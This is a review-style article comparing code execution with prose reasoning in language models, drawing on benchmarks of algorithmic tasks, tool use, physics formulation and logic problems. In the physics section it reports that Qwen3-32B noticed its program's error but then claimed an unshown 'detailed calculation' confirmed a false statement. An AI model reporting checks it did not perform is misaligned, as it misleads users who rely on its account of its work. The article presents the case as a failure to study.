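A model that uses code writes its reasoning as a program and hands that program to an interpreter. Either step could explain the gains over reasoning in prose. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two by testing three routes on 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, graph problems and optimisation. In the first route, the model reasons in prose. In the second, it writes a Python program and then works out in text what the program would return. In the third, an interpreter runs that same program.

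On these tasks, writing the reasoning as code made almost no difference to accuracy unless the code was executed. Averaged over six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy was 17.21% with prose, 17.37% with simulated code and 48.84% with executed code. Execution beat prose by 31.6 points, while simulation beat it by only 0.15 points (95% interval −0.30 to +0.61).

The size of the gap depends heavily on the tasks. On ten of the 40, none of the three routes produced a correct answer. These ten include sorting and scheduling, for which textbooks give correct programs, so the answer format or the task statement may have caused these failures. On the hard optimisation and routing problems, running code raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7%.

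The gap is also smaller for stronger models. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. The last figure covers only 324 responses, apparently because Tong and colleagues left out those they could not parse. If the missing responses count as wrong, it drops to 50.0%. They report 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the last two figures cover only 158 and 138 responses. Prose would score highest if the missing ones counted as wrong, so the Opus result is weak evidence either way.

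### When execution lowers the total error

Tong and colleagues also give a small decision model for comparing the second and third routes. Let $C$ be the event that the program returns the right answer when run. Let $e$ be the probability that the model simulates such a program wrongly, and $r$ the probability that it reaches the right answer even though the program is faulty. The error rates are then

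$$\text{run: } P(\neg C), \qquad \text{simulate: } P(C)\,e + P(\neg C)(1-r)$$

and subtracting the first from the second gives

$$P(C)\,e - P(\neg C)\,r$$

The first term is the share of problems where the program is correct but the model gets a wrong answer by simulating it. The second is the share where the program is faulty but the model gets the right answer by simulating it. Execution is better when the first is larger. Tong and colleagues measured 33.08% and 1.61%, a gap of 31.47 points in favor of execution. When the models simulated their programs, they got wrong answers for about two thirds of the correct ones and right answers for about 3% of the faulty ones.

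Both routes use the same program, so this comparison leaves out the errors that come from having to write one. Tong and colleagues address that question with a proof that, in a simplified linear setting, reasoning in code is never worse than reasoning in prose. The proof assumes that code and prose contain the same relevant information and that prose only adds variation in wording. A program that leaves out a condition of the problem breaks the first assumption, and they list this case among the limits of the theory.

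Their own data give some reason for doubt. They had models translate programs back into prose, then supplied the translation as reasoning. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the translation raised accuracy from 39.0% to 52.0%, while the original written reasoning raised it to 56.5%. They found no significant difference between the two in the main test, but the translation did worse in all seven versions they list for this model.

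Extending the decision model to formulation takes two more quantities. Let $f$ be the probability that the model formulates the problem correctly, and $g$ the probability that it then carries out the solution without error. If a wrong formulation never leads to the right answer, accuracy is $fg$, and code is better when $f_{\text{code}}\,g_{\text{code}} > f_{\text{text}}\,g_{\text{text}}$. The same condition can be written in terms of errors:

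$$f_{\text{text}}(1-g_{\text{text}}) - f_{\text{code}}(1-g_{\text{code}}) > f_{\text{text}} - f_{\text{code}}$$

The left side is the share of execution errors that code removes, and the right side is the share of formulation errors that it adds. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| Out of 100 problems | Long count, text | Long count, code | Conceptual question, text | Conceptual question, code |
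|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formulation | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Right formulation, wrong execution | 40 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Correct answer | 50 | 78 | 85 | 69 |

On the long counts, code removes 38 execution errors and adds 10 formulation errors, so the model gains 28 answers. On the conceptual questions, it removes 4 execution errors and adds 20 formulation errors, so the model loses 16. The interpreter is equally reliable in both cases, but the model made few execution errors in text on the conceptual questions, so the interpreter had little to fix. An unfamiliar problem can also make code the worse choice if it lowers $f_{\text{code}}$ more than $f_{\text{text}}$.

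Even on algorithmic tasks, code usually fails without warning. Of the failed programs that Tong and colleagues classified, 70% ran but returned a wrong answer. The rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time.

### How the models of 2024 chose

The 2024 study by Chen and colleagues was an early systematic look at this choice. It covered six models (o1-preview, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral-8x7B) and 14 tasks in mathematics, logic, planning and symbol manipulation. The simple mean of GPT-4o's published success rates was 65% when it had to answer in text and 67% when it had to use code. Choosing the better method for each task in hindsight would have raised the mean to 74%.

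When GPT-4o could choose between text and code, it multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code, and got both right. It made errors on mid-sized numbers, which it still multiplied in text although they were too long for that. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at much smaller numbers and got every multiplication right, while GPT-4o got 84% right. The difference was larger on Game 24, where the model has to combine given numbers into an expression equal to 24. GPT-4o always answered in text and solved 18% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote code and solved 62%.

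GPT-3.5 did better still. GPT-4o-mini's programs often just evaluated an expression that the model had already guessed, whereas a GPT-3.5 program printed in the paper searches through the possible expressions. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger models' poor results to overconfidence in their written reasoning. They inferred this from the models' behaviour, but it fits the pattern in the multiplications.

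They then tried three ways of steering the choice:

- adding an instruction to use code to the interpreter's prompt
- having the model answer once in text and once in code, and then combine the two answers
- having the model rate its confidence in each method and use the one with the higher rating

Chen and colleagues normalised each result by dividing it by the best result any method achieved on that task. GPT-4o scored 83.5 with the plain interpreter and 85.7, 88.1 and 86.9 with the three methods. Answering twice was the best method on average across the models, but it uses more tokens. Among the models tested with self-rating on all 14 tasks, it worked only for the strongest. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral each did at least as well, and usually better, when simply told to use code.

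### What a demand for code does

A prompt that requires code takes away the model's choice of method, which helps on some problems and hurts on others. When Chen and colleagues added this instruction for GPT-4o with a code interpreter, its score on Game 24 rose from 18% to 63%, but its score on a logic puzzle about who is lying fell from 94% to 74%. ReasonZoo's physics scores also fell most under the prompt that required code.

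Telling a model to answer in code can also fail on problems that suit code. Without the built-in interpreter, GPT-4o solved 23% of the Game 24 problems when told to answer in text and 5% when told to answer in code. It wrote code every time, but much of that code was reasoning put into Python syntax, with a guessed answer and no search. With the standard prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, it solved 88%. But with the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved 1% of the multiplication problems, compared with 100% when it was simply asked for code. So wording that works for one model may not work for another.

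Chen and colleagues built *CodeSteer* to address both problems. They trained a small Llama model to guide GPT-4o for up to five rounds. In each round, the small model prompts GPT-4o to use text or code, prompts it to improve its program, or accepts the answer. One check scans the program for signs of real computation, such as loops and searches, and another has GPT-4o write separate code to test its answer. On 37 tasks, GPT-4o's normalised score was 53.3 alone and 86.4 with *CodeSteer*. OpenAI's interpreter scored 70.5, and a trained model that chose between text and code only once, at the start, scored 77.9.

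The score was thus 8.5 points higher when the choice could be revised than when it was made only once. The checks mattered most on the nine tasks absent from the guide's training, where the score was 81.3 with the full system and 64.2 without the test of the answer. A later system, R1-Code-Interpreter, trains the answering model to make the choice itself.

Written reasoning has also improved since GPT-4o, and this has changed which problems call for code. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o1 solved 80% of the Game 24 problems and all the block-stacking problems in text, but it still solved none of the Sudokus.

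### Overuse and underuse in newer models

A model can use code where it adds nothing, or avoid it where it is needed. Zeng and colleagues tested for both errors by giving models an optional Python tool on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and on AIME, a harder math competition. They called a problem simple if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without the tool. On simple GSM8K problems, the average accuracy of six models available through APIs fell from 93.2% to 86.4% with the tool. On the other problems, it rose from 16.4% to 46.0%.

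Both changes are exaggerated because Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems by the same scores they used as the baseline. A problem that the model solved unusually often by chance often lands in the simple group, and its score would tend to fall on a second test even without a tool. Averaging the two groups, weighted by size, removes this bias. GPT-5.2 then falls from 95.3% to 91.5% and Gemini 3 Pro from 85.2% to 83.0%, and five of the six models lose between two and ten points. The sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, rises from 36% to 70%, but 36% is implausibly low for that model on grade-school problems, which suggests a fault in the text-only run.

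Tool calls may not be the main cause of the losses. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per simple problem, so it used the tool in at most a tenth of its attempts. To account for its 4.3-point drop, the tool would have had to turn more than 40% of those attempts from right to wrong. A longer prompt or a change in answer format could have caused some of the drop.

The evidence that models choose badly is stronger than the evidence that these choices lower their accuracy. Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 text-only answers per problem to measure how reliably each model could solve it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved in text more than 90% of the time. On problems it solved less than 20% of the time, it often made no calls, and so did Gemini 3 Pro.

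Zeng and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer and doesn't penalize tool calls. As they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. With a small penalty for each call in a correct answer, calls in the final test fell by two thirds and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The lack of a penalty explains unnecessary calls, but it can't fully explain lost accuracy, since a model that judged the probabilities correctly would still avoid a call that made its answer worse. The researchers therefore also argue that the models underestimate their own knowledge and overestimate the tool.

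Asking models to use tools sparingly doesn't solve the problem of unnecessary calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six Qwen3 and Llama models on 2,250 tasks with tools including calculators, code runners and look-up services. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Instructing models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. When the prompt described tools as expensive, the models made about half a call fewer per task, but accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones, where they needed the tools. Having the models first reason about whether they needed a tool made the overall loss of accuracy larger. The Llama models often wrote that they would call a tool but never made a valid call.

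Sun and colleagues found better information in the models' internal activations. They trained a simple classifier on activations recorded just before each model began to answer, to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task the model would fail without a tool and one it would solve, the classifier ranked the two correctly 89% to 96% of the time. They then used its prediction to start the model's response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

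This result doesn't fully support the title's claim that models "already know". Many of the hard tasks are easy to recognise because they contain trillion-scale numbers or invented names, although the classifier also did well within each level of difficulty. More importantly, the classifier predicts whether the model will fail when it reasons in text, and on an unfamiliar problem the model may fail with code as well. A classifier that predicts whether code would help would need training labels from attempts at the same problems with and without code.

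## Turning a physics problem into a program

Whether code helps depends partly on $f_{\text{code}}$, the chance that a model formulates the problem correctly when it writes a program. Physics is a good place to examine this step because it was the only ReasonZoo category in which every general-purpose model did worse with code. In one failure that Zhao and colleagues print, Qwen3-32B answered a question about a ball and a spring correctly in text but incorrectly with code. The question is short enough to solve by hand, so a reader can find exactly where the program went wrong.

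### What to settle before writing code

In a mechanics problem, the model has to settle five things before it writes any code:

1. the system: which objects matter, and how they are connected
2. the geometry: how distances and angles change as the objects move
3. the forces: how large each one is, and which way it points
4. the conditions: what the question states or implies about the start, the limits and any equilibrium
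5. the unknown: which quantity the question asks for, and in which direction

The order matters because later items depend on earlier ones. If a spring's length is wrong, its force is wrong, and so is every equation that contains that force.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, train small models to write out a similar list before they calculate. (A different Zhang led the work on code-enabled models described earlier.) In one of the paper's examples, a heat engine drives a refrigerator, and the problem is to find how much heat the refrigerator gives off. The key line of the formulation sets the work the engine puts out equal to the work the refrigerator takes in. This connects what would otherwise be two unrelated textbook problems, and the rest is arithmetic. The engine turns 1,000 J of heat into 500 J of work, and the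 refrigerator gives off 2,500 J of heat.

### A ball on a rough rod

In the ReasonZoo question, a light spring of natural length $l$ runs from a fixed point O to a ball of mass $m$, which slides on a rough vertical rod. The coefficient of friction is 0.5. The point on the rod nearest to O is P, at a distance of $l/2$, so OP is perpendicular to the rod. M lies above P and N below it, both at distance $l$ from O. The ball stays at rest if it is placed at P. It then makes a separate trip, starting at M and moving down. The model has to pick the true statements:

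- A: The spring's stiffness $k$ is $4mg/l$.
- B: At $l/2$ below P, the ball's acceleration is $(3\sqrt2-4)g$.
- C: Between M and N, friction falls and then rises.
- D: Friction does equal work from M to P and from P to N.

The question also opens with an irrelevant sentence about two pieces of rope, which the model has to ignore.

Let $y$ be the ball's distance below P, negative above it. By Pythagoras, the length of the spring is

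$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{l^2}{4} + y^2}$$

Between M and N this is less than $l$, so the spring is compressed and pushes the ball away from O with force $F = k(l-s)$. The sideways part of this push, $F\,\frac{l/2}{s}$, presses the ball against the rod and causes the friction. The vertical part is $F\,\frac{y}{s}$, which points down when the ball is below P and up when it is above. While the ball slides down, friction points up, so

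$$ma = mg + F\,\frac{y}{s} - 0.5\,F\,\frac{l/2}{s}$$

At P the spring is horizontal and has length $l/2$, so it presses the ball against the rod with force $kl/2$. The maximum friction is then $kl/4$. If the ball is only just at rest, the maximum friction equals its weight $mg$, which gives $k = 4mg/l$, so statement A is true.

At $l/2$ below P, the spring's length is $l/\sqrt2$, and its force is

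$$F = \frac{4mg}{l}\left(l - \frac{l}{\sqrt2}\right) = (4-2\sqrt2)\,mg$$

The spring now makes an angle of 45° with the rod, so its sideways and downward parts are equal. Each is $(2\sqrt2-2)\,mg$, and friction is half of that. Therefore

$$ma = mg + (2\sqrt2-2)\,mg - (\sqrt2-1)\,mg = \sqrt2\,mg$$

The acceleration is about $1.41g$ downwards. Statement B gives about $0.24g$, so it is false. A model could reject B without working out any of these numbers. At this point the spring's downward force on the ball is twice the friction holding it back, so the acceleration must be greater than $g$, however stiff the spring is.

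We can check the other two statements with the formula for friction, which simplifies to $mg\left(\frac{l}{s}-1\right)$. Friction is zero at M, rises to $mg$ at P and falls back to zero at N, so C is false because it reverses the order. Since $s$ depends only on $y^2$, friction is the same at equal distances above and below P, so D is true. The correct answer is A and D.

The reader has to supply two conditions that the question omits. The first is that friction is at its limit. Statement A depends on this, but "at rest" implies only that $k$ is at least $4mg/l$. The second is that the ball gets a push at M. If it started from rest, gravity would supply $0.87\,mgl$ of energy on the way to P, but the spring and friction together would take up $0.95\,mgl$, so the ball would stop before P. Statements C and D presuppose that it reaches N.

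### The program that Qwen3-32B wrote

With the tool, Qwen3-32B also found that $k = 4mg/l$. It then wrote a short program to test statement B. The program defines symbols for the mass, gravity and length, and stores the formula for $k$. It adds the distance from O to P and the distance below P, both $l/2$, and stores the sum as the ball's position. It then sets `acceleration_B = g` and ends by printing that value.

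The formulation error is that the program adds the two distances as if they lay along one line, which gives a spring length of $l$. The distances are at right angles, so the correct length is $l/\sqrt2$. At length $l$ the spring would exert no force, so the ball would not press on the rod and would fall freely with acceleration $g$. The program's geometry also contradicts the question, in which the spring reaches length $l$ at N, about $0.87l$ below P.

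The interpreter did no meaningful calculation. The program stores the position and the stiffness but never uses them, and it leaves out the coefficient of friction entirely. The model worked out the acceleration without running code, then used the interpreter only to print the result, so changing the friction would not have changed the output.

Even this output would have led to the correct answer, since $g$ is not $0.24g$. But Qwen3-32B overrode it. The model correctly identified its error in treating the spring as unstretched, but instead of fixing the program and running it again, it wrote that a detailed calculation confirmed B, and answered A, B and D. The printed transcript is abridged and does not include that calculation. Having the compressed spring pull the ball towards O, instead of pushing it away, gives an acceleration of exactly $(3\sqrt2-4)g$ upwards. The model may have made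 that mistake, or it may have just copied the value from the question.

The text-only run got the right answer, but its physics was also wrong. It calculated an acceleration of $(1+\sqrt2)g$, about $2.41g$, and rejected B because the numbers did not match. Almost any other wrong value would also have led it to reject B.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the case differently. In their account, the text-only model found a subtle flaw in B, while the concepts were too abstract to translate into a computation, and the attempt to use code disrupted the model's reasoning. But there is nothing abstract about the quantity in B, and a correct program is short:

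```python
from math import sqrt
m = g = l = 1
mu = 0.5
k = m*g / (mu*l/2)            # friction at its limit at P
y = l/2                       # distance below P
s = sqrt((l/2)**2 + y**2)     # length of the spring
F = k*(l - s)                 # push away from O
normal = F*(l/2)/s
print((m*g + F*y/s - mu*normal)/m)
```

The program prints about 1.414, in units of $g$. The model therefore formulated the problem incorrectly and then failed to use the output. Zhao and colleagues may still be right that the tool distracted the model, but a single pair of transcripts isn't enough to establish that. They report the same pattern in several models, but this is the only physics failure they show.

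### Kinds of formulation error

Small changes to the correct program show how little an interpreter can do about such errors. Each of these versions runs and prints a plausible number:

| Error in the program | Acceleration at $l/2$ below P |
|---|---|
| None | $1.41g$ down |
| Adds the two distances along a line | $1.00g$ down |
| Has the spring pull towards O | $0.24g$ up |
| Leaves out friction | $1.83g$ down |
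| Points friction the wrong way | $2.24g$ down |
| Bases friction on the ball's weight | $1.33g$ down |

Only the version in which the spring pulls would make B look true. With the other four, a model would reject B for the wrong reason and still get full marks. Multiple-choice scores can therefore hide many formulation errors, in text as well as in code.

Researchers sort such errors in different ways. *PhysMaster* (2025), a paper on an AI system for physics research, separates conceptual errors, such as a wrong law or boundary condition, from mistakes made after the right framework is in place. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems, has six types. Three concern formulation: misreading the set-up, choosing the wrong law, and getting the geometry wrong. The other three are algebra errors, arithmetic errors, and stopping too early. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum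 Field Theory* (2026) adds a type for faults in translating a derivation into code, including values typed in by hand where the program should use a parameter. The rod program contains both a geometry error and a value typed in by hand, so its classification could depend on the scheme.

That makes error counts rough, but they suggest that formulation causes a large share of failures. On a set of condensed-matter problems, *CMPhysBench* (2025) attributes 66.5% of GPT-4o's errors and 51.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to misused concepts and physical models. For Qwen3-32B, the model in the rod example, it attributes another 24.2% to misunderstanding the task. These language models are old now, and the counts are not specific to programs.

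Some losses with code come from writing the program rather than formulating the problem. Ran and colleagues gave the small model Qwen-3.5-9B their environmental problems under two prompts, one that allowed written reasoning before the code and one that demanded code alone. Its score was 10.7 points lower with code alone. In the pairs of answers they compare, its answers contain the same science under both prompts, but with code alone it more often fails to write a program that runs. The number of problems without a working program after five attempts rose from 2 to 37 per run. The strongest models they tested produced a working program for every problem within five attempts under both prompts.

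### Physics in simulation software

Engineers seldom write out every equation themselves. In finite element analysis, they describe a part to a simulation program, which divides it into small pieces and solves the equations approximately on each. The description has to include the shape, the materials, the physical laws and the conditions at the edges, so engineers still formulate the problem, using the software's terms.

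*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write such descriptions for COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial simulation package. Its 15 problems had known answers, such as the temperature at a point in a heated cylinder. Given one worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code in which 79% of the lines ran, but it produced a valid result for only one problem. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced none. Claude and GPT-4o each set only 22% of the physical properties that the reference solutions set.

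In 300 programs by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger share of lines failed in the blocks that specify the physics than in those for geometry, materials, mesh or solver. Incorrect interface names contributed to this. For example, Gemini used the name `HeatTransferinSolids` for an interface that COMSOL calls `HeatTransfer`. When the prompt included a list of valid names, the share of requested interfaces that existed rose from 54% to 100%. Errors in formulating the problem also contributed. The heated cylinder problem called for a two-dimensional cross-section, but Gemini set up a three-dimensional space and then tried to draw a flat rectangle in it. The rectangle failed, and so did every later line that referred to it.

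Mudur and colleagues tested whether Gemini struggled more with making modelling decisions or with translating them into valid commands. They gave it a step-by-step plan with the decisions already made. The plan did not consistently help, and the share of lines that ran was slightly lower with it (54%) than without it (60%). They conclude that writing valid commands was the larger obstacle. That is reasonable for this test, but a count of lines that run can't detect a wrong formulation written in valid commands.

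Mudur and colleagues' best agent could read error messages and look up commands. It raised the share of executable lines of code to 88%, but only one of its answers was within 10% of the target. In that case, the target was 18.3 °C and the agent returned 20 °C, which is COMSOL's default temperature. They take this as a sign that the agent had not really solved the problem.

Mudur and colleagues also let an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve the same problems in ordinary Python, where the vocabulary is familiar. It produced valid results for 11 of the 15, but only 4 were within 10% of the target. They attribute the misses to a lack of numerical precision, because the agent had to write its own equations and solver. The average error over the 11 results was 296%, so precision may not be the whole explanation, though a few very bad answers could account for most of that average. Some of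 the agent's equations were probably wrong, but nobody classified the errors.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured formulation errors directly in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*. They used MOOSE, an open-source simulation platform whose input files list each term of the equations. A checker can therefore read the equations from the file and compare them with an expert's version, without running the simulation or using another model. The test contained 220 requests in ordinary engineering language.

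Many of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested: 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Of the three models' 180 faulty files, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition; some had both. Other files left out a term or used the wrong starting state. For example, a file might let a substance soak into a wall that should keep it out, and the simulation would still converge to a smooth, believable solution.

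Most of these errors changed the result. Song and colleagues ran a subset of the simulations and found that 56 of 63 faulty files gave solutions that differed from the expert's by more than 1%, compared with 6 of 48 files that passed every check. The median error for the faulty files was nearly twice the size of the correct solution.

In a second test, newer models first wrote down the specification they intended to follow. Of the files that ran, 68% of GPT-6 Sol's and 30% of GPT-6.1 Terra's had a fault. These figures probably understate what the models can do, because Song and colleagues ran the OpenAI models with reasoning switched off. The checker also flags some equivalent versions as faults, such as the same problem in other units. And a model that gives a wrong coefficient may have understood the physics but misunderstood how to enter the number in MOOSE.

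### Supplying a better formulation

A more direct test changes only the formulation. Zhang and colleagues did this with 400 physics problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attempted each problem three times: with no physical model written out beforehand, with one it had written itself, and with one written by the stronger Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Physical model supplied | Correct, of 400 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
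| None | 72 | 18.0% |
| Its own | 80 | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash's | 154 | 38.5% |

Having the small language model write out its own physical model made no clear difference to its score, since a gap of eight problems could easily be chance. Giving it the stronger model's version nearly doubled the score. If $g$, the chance of carrying out a correct formulation without error, was the same in both cases, the small model formulated problems correctly about half as often as the stronger one (20.0 ÷ 38.5).

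That estimate gives the formulation generous credit, because the supplied text includes equations that may also have saved the small model some algebra. When Zhang and colleagues prepared similar texts for training, Qwen3.5-Flash could see the reference solution, and they don't say whether it could here. The small model worked in prose, without an interpreter, and still failed on 246 problems. Some of those failures were probably calculation errors that code would have prevented.

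Song and colleagues found that a reliable check can introduce errors when the model has formulated the problem wrongly. They had each model write a specification of the problem and then a MOOSE file. A checker reported every difference between the two, and the model revised its file. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and the newer GPT-6 Luna, this left the file further from the expert's version than asking the model to check its own work. The specification was often wrong where the file had been right, and the model changed the file to match. This happened in 28 of the 35 cases in which GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse after the report.

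Song and colleagues then corrected the specifications in three steps. The report became more useful at each step, and once they had corrected every error they could, it beat the self-check for all three models.

Current models do much better when someone else has formulated the problem. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 finite element tasks, each with a detailed description of the physical problem, the numerical method, and the inputs and outputs. Without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in 87.1% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in 82.4%. These results can't be compared directly with those for MOOSE, because the models, tasks and reasoning settings differ. But they suggest the best models can usually turn a complete formulation into code, even for demanding physics.

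Some tasks remained hard even with the full description. One asked for the functions that describe how a particular triangular element bends, and the 15 models solved it in only 4 of 75 attempts. When six models were given a simple agent that could run and revise its programs, reliability rose on 41 of the 102 combinations of model and task and fell on 12.

### Physics questions that resist computation

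Some physics questions are hard to answer with a program, though fewer than the label "abstract" suggests. A program can't determine what an incomplete question means. In the rod problem, a program that assumes friction is at its limit will print $4mg/l$ with no sign that this assumption was missing from the question.

Choosing an approximation also depends on facts about the situation that the model needs before it writes the program, such as whether a spring's mass is small enough to ignore or whether a standard formula still applies. A program can compare two approximations, but only if the model includes both. Ran and colleagues tested this kind of judgement with altered textbook problems in which the usual method no longer held.

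A numerical run can refute a general claim by finding one exception, but it can't prove the claim by checking examples. Statement D holds for any stiffness and any coefficient of friction, provided the ball completes the trip, and a one-sentence argument from the symmetry of the set-up proves this. A program that adds up the friction along each half of the path would confirm it for only one set of values. Symbolic algebra software can sometimes prove the general result, but the model first has to write the claim as an equation.

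Questions that ask for an explanation, such as why a spinning top stays upright, are better answered in prose, although a calculation can rule out some possible explanations.

The rod question fits none of these groups. A program can easily check B but adds little, because the whole calculation takes a few lines by hand. Qwen3-32B used 11,720 tokens on the question in text and 19,040 with the tool.

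## Turning grammar and logic problems into programs

Grammar and logic puzzles usually state all their rules, unlike physics problems, which rarely state everything a program needs and leave the model to supply the rest. For many of these puzzles, a known algorithm finds the exact answer. If a model using code still gets such a puzzle wrong, it most likely made a mistake in translating the rules into a program.

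### A grammar with three rules

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings. Each rule replaces a single placeholder with a sequence of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. The following grammar has one placeholder, S, and three terminals, the symbols that can appear in a finished string:

$$S \to aSa, \qquad S \to bSb, \qquad S \to c$$

To build a string, start with S and apply rules until no placeholder is left:

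$$S \Rightarrow bSb \Rightarrow baSab \Rightarrow bacab$$

In ReasonZoo's formal-language category, Zhao and colleagues give the model a computer-generated grammar and a partly completed string, and ask for the missing terminal. With the grammar above, the string might be "b a c a ?". The first two rules add the same letter on both sides, so the letters after c mirror those before it, and the missing terminal is b.

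Suppose a model replaces the rules with a description of what the strings look like: any a's and b's, then c, then any a's and b's. In Python, that becomes:

```python
import re
for x in "abc":
    if re.fullmatch("[ab]*c[ab]*", "baca" + x):
        print(x)
        break
```

The program prints `a` and raises no error. The pattern captures two facts about the grammar, that every string has exactly one c and that all other letters are a or b, but it omits the mirror constraint. Of all five-letter strings, the pattern accepts 80 and the grammar generates 4. No pattern built from these basic parts could express the missing constraint, because checking the second half requires storing a first half of any length.

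Stopping at the first match also hid the fault. If the program had tried every symbol, it would have printed both `a` and `b`, which would have revealed the fault because the puzzle should have only one answer.

A correct program keeps the rules and searches the derivations:

```python
rules = {"S": ["aSa", "bSb", "c"]}

def derives(form, target):
    if len(form) > len(target):
        return False
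    i = next((i for i, s in enumerate(form) if s in rules), None)
    if i is None:
        return form == target
    if form[:i] != target[:i]:
        return False
    return any(derives(form[:i] + r + form[i+1:], target)
               for r in rules[form[i]])

for x in "abc":
    if derives("S", "baca" + x):
        print(x)
```

The function expands the first placeholder in every possible way. It stops exploring a branch when the string gets too long or the letters before the placeholder don't match the target. It prints only `b`.

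Even this program is correct only for some grammars. The length check works because none of the three rules makes a string shorter. With a rule that deletes a placeholder, the check could discard a valid derivation. Standard parsing algorithms handle every context-free grammar, in time that grows at most with the cube of the string's length. Zhao and colleagues suggest the Python library `nltk`, which includes such parsers, in the one-program prompt they used. A model could copy the rules into one of these parsers and let the library do the search.

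None of the four cases that Zhao and colleagues print is a grammar problem, so it is unclear whether their models lost constraints as in this example, copied the rules wrongly, or made some other mistake.

### Logic problems in four representations

A larger study, *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, May 2025), measures how often programs for logic problems run and how often they are right. It uses a collection of 66 problem sets. Some ask what follows from given premises, some ask for a rule that fits examples, and some ask for a premise that would explain a conclusion. Others mix these with dates, tables, wordplay or arithmetic.

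Each model answered in four ways: in ordinary text, as a Python program, as a Z3 program, and as a program for a constraint solver. Z3 checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. The constraint solver takes variables, their possible values and the conditions they must meet, and searches for values that meet every condition. The models saw no worked examples, but they could revise a program over three rounds.

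These are some of GPT-4o's results. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, with the percentage of programs that ran in brackets.

| Task | Text | Python | Z3 | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school admission puzzles | 40.9 | 50.4 (90.4) | 59.1 (83.0) | 67.8 (85.2) |
| Tracking objects through many swaps | 29.5 | 59.0 (83.5) | 36.0 (77.5) | 23.5 (49.0) |
| Closing a sequence of brackets | 90.4 | 94.4 (100.0) | 75.2 (98.8) | 35.2 (76.0) |
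| Harder bracket problems | 17.5 | 6.5 (86.5) | 7.5 (96.0) | 10.0 (88.0) |
| Inferring a rule from examples | 60.3 | 41.2 (100.0) | 21.1 (99.3) | 7.9 (97.2) |
| Hard puzzles of the "who owns the zebra" kind | 38.0 | 6.5 (19.0) | 8.5 (49.0) | 3.0 (4.0) |
| Average over all tasks | 66.7 | 64.0 (91.5) | 54.5 (87.4) | 53.0 (84.0) |

On average, 8.5% of GPT-4o's Python programs failed to run, and another 27.5% ran but gave a wrong answer. For Z3, the figures were 12.6% and 32.9%. Fixing every crash would therefore have left most of the errors. The number of faulty programs is probably higher than these figures show, because many of the tasks have yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, so a faulty program can produce the right answer by chance.

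The bracket tasks are the closest to ReasonZoo's grammar problems, since properly nested brackets form a context-free language. In the easier version, the model completes a sequence such as "( [ {", and all of GPT-4o's Python programs ran. In the harder version, the model has to find the first mistake in a step-by-step solution to a bracket problem, and 173 of 200 Python programs ran and 13 were right. Both versions use the same bracket rules, but in the harder one the program also has to represent the reasoning in the solution.

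The best representation depended on the task. Law-school puzzles consist largely of conditions on who sits where or goes when, which is the form of input a constraint solver takes, and GPT-4o did best on them with that solver. The zebra puzzles have the same form, yet only 4% of GPT-4o's constraint programs for them ran. The search may have taken too long on these larger puzzles, or the code may have been faulty.

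In Jiang and colleagues' averages, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored higher in text (75.0%) than with Python (68.6%), Z3 (61.9%) or the constraint solver (65.1%). This contradicts their claim that text beats the formal languages for every model except QwQ-32B. The model made fewer errors of meaning than GPT-4o, with 16.5% of its Python programs running but returning a wrong answer.

They also tested whether skill in one representation carries over to another. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on several thousand solutions in one representation at a time, mixed with general data, and compared the results with those of a model trained on the general data alone. They used only GPT-4o solutions that ran and gave the right answer. Training on constraint programs raised accuracy in that representation by 28.1 points but lowered it by 15.8 points in Python and 8.9 points with Z3. Training on Python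 raised accuracy in all four representations.

The loss in Python is surprising, because the constraint programs are also written in Python, using a special library. Perhaps the trained model kept setting up constraints when a plain program would have been better. Jiang and colleagues suggest only that the languages differ in structure and that Python benefits from the large amount of code in the model's earlier training.

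Training on all four representations together raised Python accuracy from 40.0% to 44.0% and the share of Python programs that ran from 75.4% to 83.5%. The share of running programs that were correct stayed at about 53%, so the accuracy gain came mostly from more programs running. With the constraint solver, the share of running programs that were correct also rose, from 38% to 54%.

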